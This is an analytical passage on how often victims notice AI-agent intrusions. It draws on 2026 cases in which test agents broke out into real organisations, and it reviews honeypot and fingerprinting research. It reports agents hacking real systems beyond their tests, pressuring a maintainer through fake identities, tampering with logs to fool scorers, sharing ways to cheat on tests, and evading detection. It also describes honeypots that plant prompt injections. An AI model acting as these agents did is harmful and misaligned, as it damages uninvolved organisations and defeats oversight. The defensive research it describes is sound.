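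In Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing, an alarm about any message counts as a success for the defenders. Here an alarm stopped further downloads of the package within about an hour, but it did not help those who already had it. Anthropic does not identify the two organisations it reached, so it is unclear whether the security company was one of them. Anthropic's post says that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, and it makes no exception for any of the three. If that is accurate, the security company, which finds malware for a living, missed an intrusion that began in its own scanner.

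The other 14 systems also ran the attacker's code, but Anthropic does not say who owned them or whether the owners ever found out. An incident database would probably have a single entry for this test, although as many as 15 organisations ran the package.

Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins either. It had held the records since April, but nobody had read the relevant parts. Irregular, the company that built and helped run these tests, gives some reasons in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. And because the models were supposed to be hacking something, monitoring software also flagged much of their legitimate activity.

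### Hugging Face notices an intruder

OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday 11 July and were active there until Monday 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Detection therefore took at most five days, compared with a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 cases.

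Hugging Face credits the discovery to AI. It uses language models to sort through security alerts, most of which are harmless, and a combination of several alerts revealed the break-in. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The agents reconstructed the sequence of events in hours rather than the days Hugging Face would usually expect.

The analysis nearly stalled when Hugging Face sent the log to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A small NGO that discovered a similar break-in might not have the hardware or staff to do this, and might not find out what the intruder had taken.

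Even Hugging Face may have responded more slowly because of the weekend. After the incident, it changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a warning had gone unread for some time, although the company does not say so.

Hugging Face could tell it was dealing with an autonomous system of AI agents, but not who was running it. It did not know which model the agents used, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight. It reported the break-in to law enforcement. According to The Decoder, it had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

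On 17 July the break-in still looked like the work of an unknown criminal or state. Four days later OpenAI disclosed that it had been an accident during its own tests. Before the disclosure, the attack and its use of AI had been identified, but not who was responsible.

### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI published a detailed chronology in its technical report on the incident. The table combines it with Hugging Face's account.

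| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and unauthorised internet access | Agents use six exposed user tokens on the platform |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside the research network; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | – |
| 5 July | Another alert; staff find that agents have taken control of a shared software server, and shut it down | – |
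| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | – |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | The agents' tests continue | Agents break into live systems |
| By 16 July | – | Staff detect the intrusion and disclose it, with the attacker unknown |
| 17 July | Staff contact Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | – |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems; staff stop the tests | – |
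| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contact the company | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of the credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | – |

The alert on 19 July was about agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not about Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found an outside account where agents had stored files, including credentials for Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same intruder. Hugging Face then reported that it had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had recognised the server name before the two companies spoke.

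OpenAI noticed parts of the problem three times before the break-in but did not recognise how serious it was. In June, its staff correctly identified which test was causing the trouble but did not think it needed to stop. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the earlier signals.

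From 9 July the agents also ran code in a container that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, which they used to relay requests and launch parts of the attack. They stored stolen credentials and attack code in somebody's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI does not say whether the customer or the account's owner noticed. It also does not say whether anyone at Hugging Face, or any of the tokens' owners, noticed the agents using the six tokens in May. Hugging Face detected the July break-in, but it may not have detected everything the agents had done on its platform.

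METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read roughly 1,300 full transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they acknowledge that this data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity.

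METR's review did not cover OpenAI's investigation, so it does not independently check when OpenAI's staff noticed each event. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought the review's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Hugging Face's dates for detecting and disclosing the break-in are easier to trust, since it published them before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

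### One website and several AI companies

Irregular had also tested models for Google, Meta and OpenAI. After learning of the problem from Anthropic, it found that other companies' models had got out of the same kind of test.

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a flaw in a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI wrote that the affected parties had since been notified, but did not say whether they already knew about the break-in.

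Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 but describes the victim only as an undisclosed organisation. Meta said the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. The article also cited a report in The Information that the model had altered the victim's internal systems. The victim might have noticed such changes, but neither the letter nor Meta's statement addresses whether it did.

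Google took the longest to go public. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials left in a public repository in the other two. Google's head of security engineering said that her team had contacted the companies, but she did not say what they had known before that.

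The companies' figures add up to eight victims of the Irregular tests: three for Anthropic, three for Google and one each for Meta and OpenAI. That total is probably too high, because Irregular says that several AI companies' models attacked the same website and that the later disclosures are not "materially separate incidents" from the one first announced on 30 July. If all four companies' models entered that website and there was no other overlap, the total is five. It could be as low as three if Google's other two victims were the same as Anthropic's, though nothing suggests that they were.

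Irregular says the website lacked several common security practices, which made it easy for most leading models to enter. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked it in four runs, so the owner had several chances to notice. If the owner was one of the two organisations that Anthropic reached, it noticed none of the attacks.

These disclosures also show how quickly the number of known attacks can grow without any change in the number of actual attacks. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July helped OpenAI recognise its own role. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's warning led Irregular to alert its other customers. By mid-September the public knew about cases at four AI companies. A chart of these cases by publication date would show a sudden rise starting in mid-July, although some of the break-ins had happened in April and May and nobody had been looking for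 them.

### Developers who recognised malicious code

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in late July, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

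In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who decide which changes the project accepts and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. The volunteer refused. The agent also used an online file-transfer service to send people messages and files, some containing malicious code. A member of the public became suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment.

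This accident resembles Star Blizzard's phishing more than the others do, because the agent used false identities and sent messages to particular people. Two of the people involved noticed something wrong. Their reports alone would not show how many others had been fooled without realising it, but AISI could check its own records for such people. It found no evidence that any of the attempts had caused real harm, but warns that in several cases the outcome depended on one person being careful. It does not say how many people received the messages or how many ignored them.

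AISI learned of the attempts from its own security monitoring, not from the people who had noticed them. On 28 July the monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found the malicious code and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so it lasted up to three days.

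AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its report. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public, so an investigator who saw only GitHub's records of that account's activity might have mistaken two companies' models for a single attacker.

### Traces that volunteers found

Some of OpenAI's agents left messages on public websites without breaking into anything. For about two months they used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, to share ways to cheat on their tests. They made more than 15,000 edits. Nolan reports that about half of their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher.

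The wiki's moderators began deleting these pages in June. The public learned of the activity only in September, when the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published its findings and Reuters reported on them. OpenAI employees had apparently known for weeks. Anyone may edit the wiki, so this was not a break-in, but it went through the same stages as a cyberattack. The moderators noticed it about three months before anyone published an attribution, even though the account names pointed to the company responsible.

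Other people then began searching for similar traces. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. Agents had also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and the requests showed up in the site's public statistics. Independent researchers found both cases, and Nolan does not mention any website owner who had reported the activity.

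Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes another group of volunteers, who traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites. The two groups' lists may overlap, so adding them together could count some websites twice. Much of the volunteers' evidence lacks independent confirmation, and they could not link most of the websites to any company. Like Hugging Face on 16 July, they could read what the agents had written but could not tell who was running them.

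### What share of the victims noticed?

The next table sets out what each organisation has published about whether its targets noticed.

| Case | When it happened | When the public heard | Did the targets notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 30 July | Two did not; the third had not replied when Anthropic published |
| Google, three companies | May | September | Not stated |
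| Meta, one organisation | Not stated | 5 August | Not stated |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test, one website | Not stated | 4 August | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Yes, within five days |
| OpenAI, Modal's customer and the Organization 1 account | From 9 July | August | Not stated |
| AISI, developers and others | 25–28 July | Early August | At least two people did, and the attempts failed |

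Clear answers therefore exist for only three victims. The AISI case does not belong with them because nobody there became a victim.

If Anthropic's two organisations, both of which were unaware, were a random sample of all victims, the 95% confidence interval for the share that fail to notice would run from about 16% to 100%. At the lower limit, the chance that two randomly chosen victims would both be unaware is 2.5% (0.158² = 0.025). The upper limit is 100% because the result is consistent with no victim ever noticing.

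Adding Hugging Face makes it two out of three. If p is the share that fail to notice, the chance of at least two unaware victims among three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is the probability that a victim does not notice, the chance that at least two of the three do not notice is 3p² − 2p³, which equals 2.5% when p is about 9%. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − p³, which equals 2.5% when p is about 99%. The interval for p therefore runs from 9% to 99%. Reporting that 67% of the victims had not noticed would be correct, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about victims in general.

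Google and Meta between them entered the systems of four organisations and contacted or investigated them, but did not publish whether the organisations already knew about the intrusions. The last two rows of the table below assume that these four are not among the victims already counted.

| Victims included | Did not notice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two | 2 of 2 | 16–100% |
| The same two and Hugging Face | 2 of 3 | 9–99% |
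| Four more, if none of them noticed | 6 of 7 | 42–99.6% |
| Four more, if all of them noticed | 2 of 7 | 4–71% |

Either result would still leave a wide range but would rule out some extreme possibilities. Each company could have reported its result in one sentence of its disclosure.

Counting test runs to enlarge the sample would be a mistake, because Claude attacked one company in four runs, and all four met the same defences. If that company had no monitoring, all four would go unnoticed for the same reason, and the last three would add little information. If it was one of the two companies that Anthropic reached, five runs would have gone unnoticed, and counting them with Hugging Face would give five out of six, with an interval of 36% to 99.6%.

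Anthropic's two cases avoid the main problem with most published counts because finding them didn't depend on the victims noticing. Anthropic found them by searching all the relevant runs. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably also have been counted even if nobody there had noticed it, because OpenAI's own systems raised an alert on 19 July and the stolen credentials would have led OpenAI's staff to Hugging Face.

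The organisation that Anthropic could not reach may differ from the other victims, because a company that does not answer an urgent security warning for three days may not be watching its systems closely either. If it also missed the break-in, the result would be three out of four, with an interval of 19% to 99%. If it noticed, the result would be two out of four, with an interval of 7% to 93%.

### Weak targets and noisy attackers

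Even a larger sample of such accidents could give the wrong answer for espionage. Some features of these cases suggest that the victims were less likely to notice an intrusion than a spy's victims would be.

The models tended to break into poorly defended organisations, using weak passwords, exposed credentials and well-known techniques. A model that scans 9,000 targets will usually enter the least protected one it finds, whereas a spy wants a particular ministry or think tank, which may have better monitoring. Many of the models' intrusions were probably also short. Sabin reports that Google's model stopped after recognising that it had entered real companies, and it reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Star Blizzard's operators stayed inside one American organisation for several months, which gave its staff far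 more time to notice them.

Other features have the opposite effect. Most of the agents were trying to finish a test rather than hide from the victim. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their 17,600 actions at Hugging Face failed. Failed actions often leave errors that monitoring software can detect. Someone who wanted to read a few people's files could have done it with far fewer actions. A spy who uses agents will also tell them to be careful, just as the Russian group GTG-20006 took care to turn off read receipts in its victims' WhatsApp accounts.

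Some agents did hide what they were doing, though less carefully than a good spy would. Irregular's scenario about a dishonest employee included an attempt to avoid detection. When someone challenged the agent in AISI's test, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. At OpenAI, agents tampered with records of their own actions, but METR found that they did this to fool the automated scorer they expected to mark their tests. Hugging Face had to separate the intruder's real activity from what it called decoys, though it is unclear whether the agents meant them as decoys.

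The errors could partly cancel out, but there is no way to calculate which is larger. Hugging Face has a skilled security team and its own AI models for sorting alerts, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on it. The two organisations that Anthropic's Claude entered were easier to break into, and each faced an attack from only one run or a handful of runs. Either good defences or a noisy attacker could explain why Hugging Face noticed the attack on it and the other two did not notice theirs.

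## Recognising an AI agent from the traces it leaves

Hugging Face's staff could tell from the intruder's behaviour that AI agents had broken in, but many victims would learn only that there had been a break-in. Researchers have tried to count attacking agents with honeypots that test each visitor, but investigators of real break-ins have to rely on whatever traces the attacker left.

### Palisade Research's decoy servers

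*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early attempt at such a count by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. Reworr and Volkov put badly protected servers on the internet and let attackers log in through SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. The servers used ten internet addresses in various countries, and some had names that suggested a government defence site. Reworr and Volkov also listed them in search engines that hackers use to find targets.

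Reworr and Volkov tested visitors to their servers with prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model follow new instructions. They placed it in the login banner, in files and in the output of common commands. One message mentioned a secret command that required the name of the first US president. An ordinary script would ignore the message because it can't interpret the text, but a curious person might try the command, so the researchers also measured how fast each visitor replied. In trials, their own GPT-4o agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the message and type a reply. Palisade calls a visitor a potential agent if it follows the planted instruction, and a confirmed agent if it also answers quickly.

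By January 2025 the servers had recorded about 8.1 million interactions and eight potential agents. In December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million interactions and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, report the same numbers of potential and confirmed agents for early 2026, when interactions had passed 21 million.

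The 14 potential agents amount to about one per 1.5 million interactions. This is not the share of attackers who used an agent, because a script that tries thousands of passwords counts thousands of times, and the busiest single address made 156,368 attempts. The 14 potential agents came from seven addresses, and two neighbouring addresses account for six of them, so 14 is not the number of attackers either.

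Eleven of the 14 did not pass the speed test and could have been people or slow agents. In one early session, the visitor followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought the visitor was probably human.

The opposite error, missing a real agent, is harder to measure. An agent that ignores the planted text looks like a script, and speed does not distinguish the two because most scripts also reply within 1.7 seconds. If only a tenth of agents followed the instructions, 14 detections would imply 140 agents. If one in a hundred did, they would imply 1,400, still only one per 15,000 interactions. Agents were therefore probably rare among the visitors to these servers, at least until early 2026.

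That conclusion can't be extended to espionage. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that most of the traffic was probably opportunistic scanning of low-value targets. A spy who wants a particular diplomat's email has no reason to log in to an unknown server. The test also detects only agents that work without a person, so it would miss a hacker who asks a chatbot for help.

### Traps that do not rely on planted instructions

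Between December 2025 and early 2026, the servers recorded more than four million further interactions but no new potential agents. The earlier rate would have produced about four. With so few expected cases, the absence could be due to chance, but newer models may also be more likely to recognise the planted text.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues later tested this in *Say Shibboleth* (2026), running agents based on five recent models against a decoy that used a similar injection to ask for the model's name. No agent gave its model's real name in 30 runs. In the 21 runs where the researchers could judge what the agent had noticed, it always identified the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 it also called the server a trap. The agents often replied anyway, for example with an empty message or a made-up name. A honeypot like Palisade's might therefore still detect some of them, but the agents'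 operators would learn that they had found a decoy.

Pasquini and colleagues built traps that request information as part of a normal procedure. One releases fake credentials only after visitors state which model they use and write several short work documents. The researchers can then compare the writing with samples from known models. Across 15 models, they used the stated name and the writing together to identify the right one in 90 to 92% of runs on two of the traps, compared with about 7% for guessing. With another trap, they identified the agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, in 92% of runs by observing how it handled things like slow replies.

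Investigators who rely only on the names agents give for themselves can be misled. Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, and 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model. An investigator who believed the first name given would have been right in 76% of runs and would have blamed the wrong company in some of the others. Ignoring names that agents often give falsely raised the figure to 89%. When the researchers told agents to give a particular false name, the stated name was right in only 8% of runs, but researchers could still identify the model from its writing in 77%.

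Every visitor in the experiment was an agent, so the results show how well the traps distinguish one model from another, but not how well they distinguish agents from people and scripts. On the open internet, most errors could come from classifying people and scripts as agents. If one visitor in a million were an agent and the traps misclassified one in 10,000 of the others, there would be about 100 false detections for each real one. Pasquini and colleagues have put a few traps online and recorded some real attacks, including one by a DeepSeek model that was not among the 15. They have not published a total that could update Palisade's.

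Such traps could be especially useful for open-weight models, which leave no provider logs. Other researchers have gone further and run their own code inside the attacking agent. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports tests by the security company NebuSec on ARTEX, an open-source agent for security testing that criminals also use. Six of NebuSec's decoys ran code inside the agent in 33 of 36 runs, and a seventh did so in all eight of its runs. These were laboratory tests of one version of one tool. Pasquini and colleagues regard similar techniques as a form of hacking back, which few defenders could use against a real attacker.

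### What investigators can tell after an attack

The most direct evidence of AI in malware is a request to a language model. In mid-2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, documented LAMEHUG, a program that Russian state-sponsored hackers had used against Ukrainian targets. (*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* credits Google with the discovery.) According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, LAMEHUG requested commands from a language model during the attack instead of carrying them all in its own code. Anyone who analyses the program can find the request, so there is little doubt that the attack used AI. But the request does not show that AI chose the targets or directed the campaign, and people may have done both.

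Google documented the malware PROMPTFLUX in 2025. It contained an instruction for Gemini to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. A security product that recognises malware by its exact code would struggle to detect each new version. But the program still had to contact Gemini, and defenders could look for those requests.

Signs of AI-written code are weaker evidence. In 2026, Google and Microsoft inferred AI's help from pointless checks and unusually detailed comments in code. Such signs suggest that a model helped write a program, perhaps months before anyone used it, but they don't show who operated it. They will also become less informative as more programmers use AI.

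In investigations, as in Palisade's honeypot, speed rules out a person typing but not a script, so investigators also need to see the intruder adapt. A web honeypot described in a summary on daily.dev received 58 requests in 19 minutes through the Tor network. The visitor switched between tools, picked fake credentials out of comments in the page's code and changed strategy partway through. An agent is a plausible explanation, but a skilled person with a few scripts could have done much of this, and the summary includes no evidence from the attacker's side that would settle it.

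The most detailed findings come from attackers' own computers. While the malware VoidLink was still in development, the security company Check Point monitored the infrastructure its developer was using. It found internal documents and code, and used them to reconstruct how and when the developer had used AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes another case, in which the company Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions and permissions the attacker had given to Claude Code.

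In a third case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used a DeepSeek model with a harness called Hermes Agent. Unit 42 knew this because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a defender who could see only the targeted systems would have had to infer the model and harness from the requests and commands that arrived there.

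Attackers who secure their servers won't appear in cases like these, so the best-documented examples of AI use may come disproportionately from careless attackers. A state group with good security could use agents just as heavily and leave only weak evidence, such as quick logins and tidy code.

### Are agents harder to detect?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect "a significant detection gap" between attacks by agents and conventional attacks. Much security software looks for things defenders have seen before, such as a known file or a familiar sequence of actions. Analysts connected Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame partly because the malicious programs shared code. If an agent wrote new code for each victim, analysts would lose that kind of link, which is one of the main ways that a discovery at one organisation leads to discoveries at others.

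Agents could also be more patient. A human spy who checks each mailbox once a fortnight can manage only a limited number, while an agent could monitor hundreds and do so little in each that it might never set off an alarm. It could take the same precautions every time, whereas a tired person might skip one. As organisations give their own AI agents routine IT work, an intruder's agent would have more legitimate activity to hide among.

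These are mostly predictions, and what researchers have observed so far is messier. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' runs, an agent using Grok 4.6 tried to open a session 123 times under 41 different names and gave its real name only once. The models' writing also stayed recognisable when the researchers told them to conceal their identity. An agent can vary the details of an attack more easily than the habits of its underlying model, and other agents using that model share those habits. Defenders who learn to recognise a model could therefore look for it in other attacks. This would help them detect agents but not attribute attacks, because a Russian intelligence officer and a teenager may use the same model.

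Agents also create records that a human hacker doesn't need, such as the session logs and configuration files that Unit 42 found. An attacker who uses an agent therefore has more records to protect and may forget to do so.

Much of the disagreement is about how many actions an attack takes and how likely each one is to raise an alarm. Suppose a person needs 200 actions, each with a 0.5% chance of raising an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that takes 2,000 actions with the same risk per action is almost certain to raise one. To match the person, it must cut the risk per action to a tenth, or 0.05%. To do better, it must cut the risk further or waste fewer actions.

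The operator can influence both numbers. Someone attacking thousands of random companies loses little if most of them notice, so they have less reason than a spy to make the agent careful. Noisy agents in tests and mass attacks are therefore good evidence about criminals in a hurry but poor evidence about espionage. The case for agents being harder to detect is strongest for espionage, but that is also where there is the least data to support it.

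Defenders' use of AI makes the comparison harder still. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an exercise in which an AI system worked alongside security analysts. The average incident response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and the number of alerts that people had to review fell by half. A response that fast could stop an intruder before they copy a mailbox. But the exercise measured how defenders handled alerts, and responding faster to alerts doesn't help against an intruder who triggers none.

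### Tests against a working defence

Tests of AI models' hacking skills often leave out the defenders. In April 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. AISI stressed that the result applied only to small, weakly defended networks. If nobody responds to alarms during such a test, a model may set them off throughout and still finish.

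*We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab* (Schoenhentz, 2026) describes a demonstration that did include a defensive response. An AI agent attacked a deliberately vulnerable copy of a company network that contained a honeypot connected to a firewall. The agent touched the honeypot during its first scan, and the firewall automatically blocked its address. Trapster, which makes the honeypot, published the demonstration, so it is partly an advertisement. It shows that a simple defence can stop an agent that begins by scanning everything, as it would stop a person or script that did the same, but not how a more careful agent would fare.

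One of the seven tasks that Pasquini and colleagues gave their agents was to get in without being noticed. Their method identified models about as accurately when they left any one task, including that one, out of its training data. But they tested whether they could name the model from a complete record of what it did, and an ordinary company would first have to notice that there was something to examine.

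Decoys may also work less well against agents that expect them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional security testers attacked a network that contained both real and decoy systems. The testers sent 52% of their commands to decoys, and only one of about 60 participants correctly identified a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study of an AI agent that recognised common open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions described what to look for, and in 19% when they did not. These results suggest that honeypots will undercount well-instructed agents, which a government would most like to know about. They do not show that agents are better than people at spotting decoys, because the two experiments used different ones.

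### A shared body for evidence

No single organisation sees all the traces of an attack that uses several AI companies' models and rented servers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which AI developers and cloud companies would pool evidence of attacking agents and warn potential victims. They model it on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share information on scams. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the shared signals were new to the organisations that received them.

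The 60% figure is a good argument for sharing because it implies that each member had been missing much of what the others knew. A similar exchange for agents could show that three suspicious accounts at three companies belonged to one attack, and could remove duplicates from published counts. As Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge, it would reveal much less about attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. Cloud companies might notice attackers who rent machines instead. The exchange could not pool evidence of attacks that no member had detected.

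Pooling would make the members' lists less independent, so the exchange would also need to record who found each attack first and how. Without that information, nobody could use the lists to estimate the number of unseen attacks. Recording it is easy if the members agree to do so at the start, but it would be nearly impossible to reconstruct later.

Whether companies would take part is uncertain. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list antitrust and privacy law, the risk of leaks and reluctance to help competitors as obstacles. They also propose a less demanding reform, a common standard for public alerts about agent attacks. Companies would state which version of a model the attacker used and report how automated the attack was, using an agreed definition. Readers could then compare Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign with other companies' figures.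 They cannot do so now because each company decides for itself what to count.

One of their suggestions for the exchange is a network of agent honeypots spread across its members. This could provide a count made in the same way every month, which company reports cannot. The operators would have to keep some honeypots unchanged while they improved others. Otherwise, a rise in detected agents might only mean that the honeypots had got better.

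### Measuring stealth directly

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls for tests of how well models avoid detection, and for simulated networks with active defences. It cites a 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues as evidence that language models can already evade some monitoring. In such tests, the testers know about every attack, so they can estimate the probability of detection. If they run 50 attacks and the defenders notice 30, the probability is about 60%. Threat reports, surveys and honeypots cannot provide that figure because they do not count the attacks they miss.

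To find out whether agents are harder to detect, testers would need to have both people and agents attack the same network with the same goals. The defenders should not know when an attack is coming, and some periods should have no attacks so that the testers can also count false alarms. The sample would have to be fairly large, because if defenders noticed 60% of 50 attacks by people and 40% of 50 by agents, the true difference could still be anywhere from about one to 39 percentage points.

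The results would apply only to defences like those in the test. A bank with staff watching its network all night might catch most agents that a small newsroom would never notice, so at least some tests should use defences like the newsroom's. Testers could publish the detection rates but share the details of what went unnoticed only with defenders, since a list of successful tricks would be most useful to attackers.
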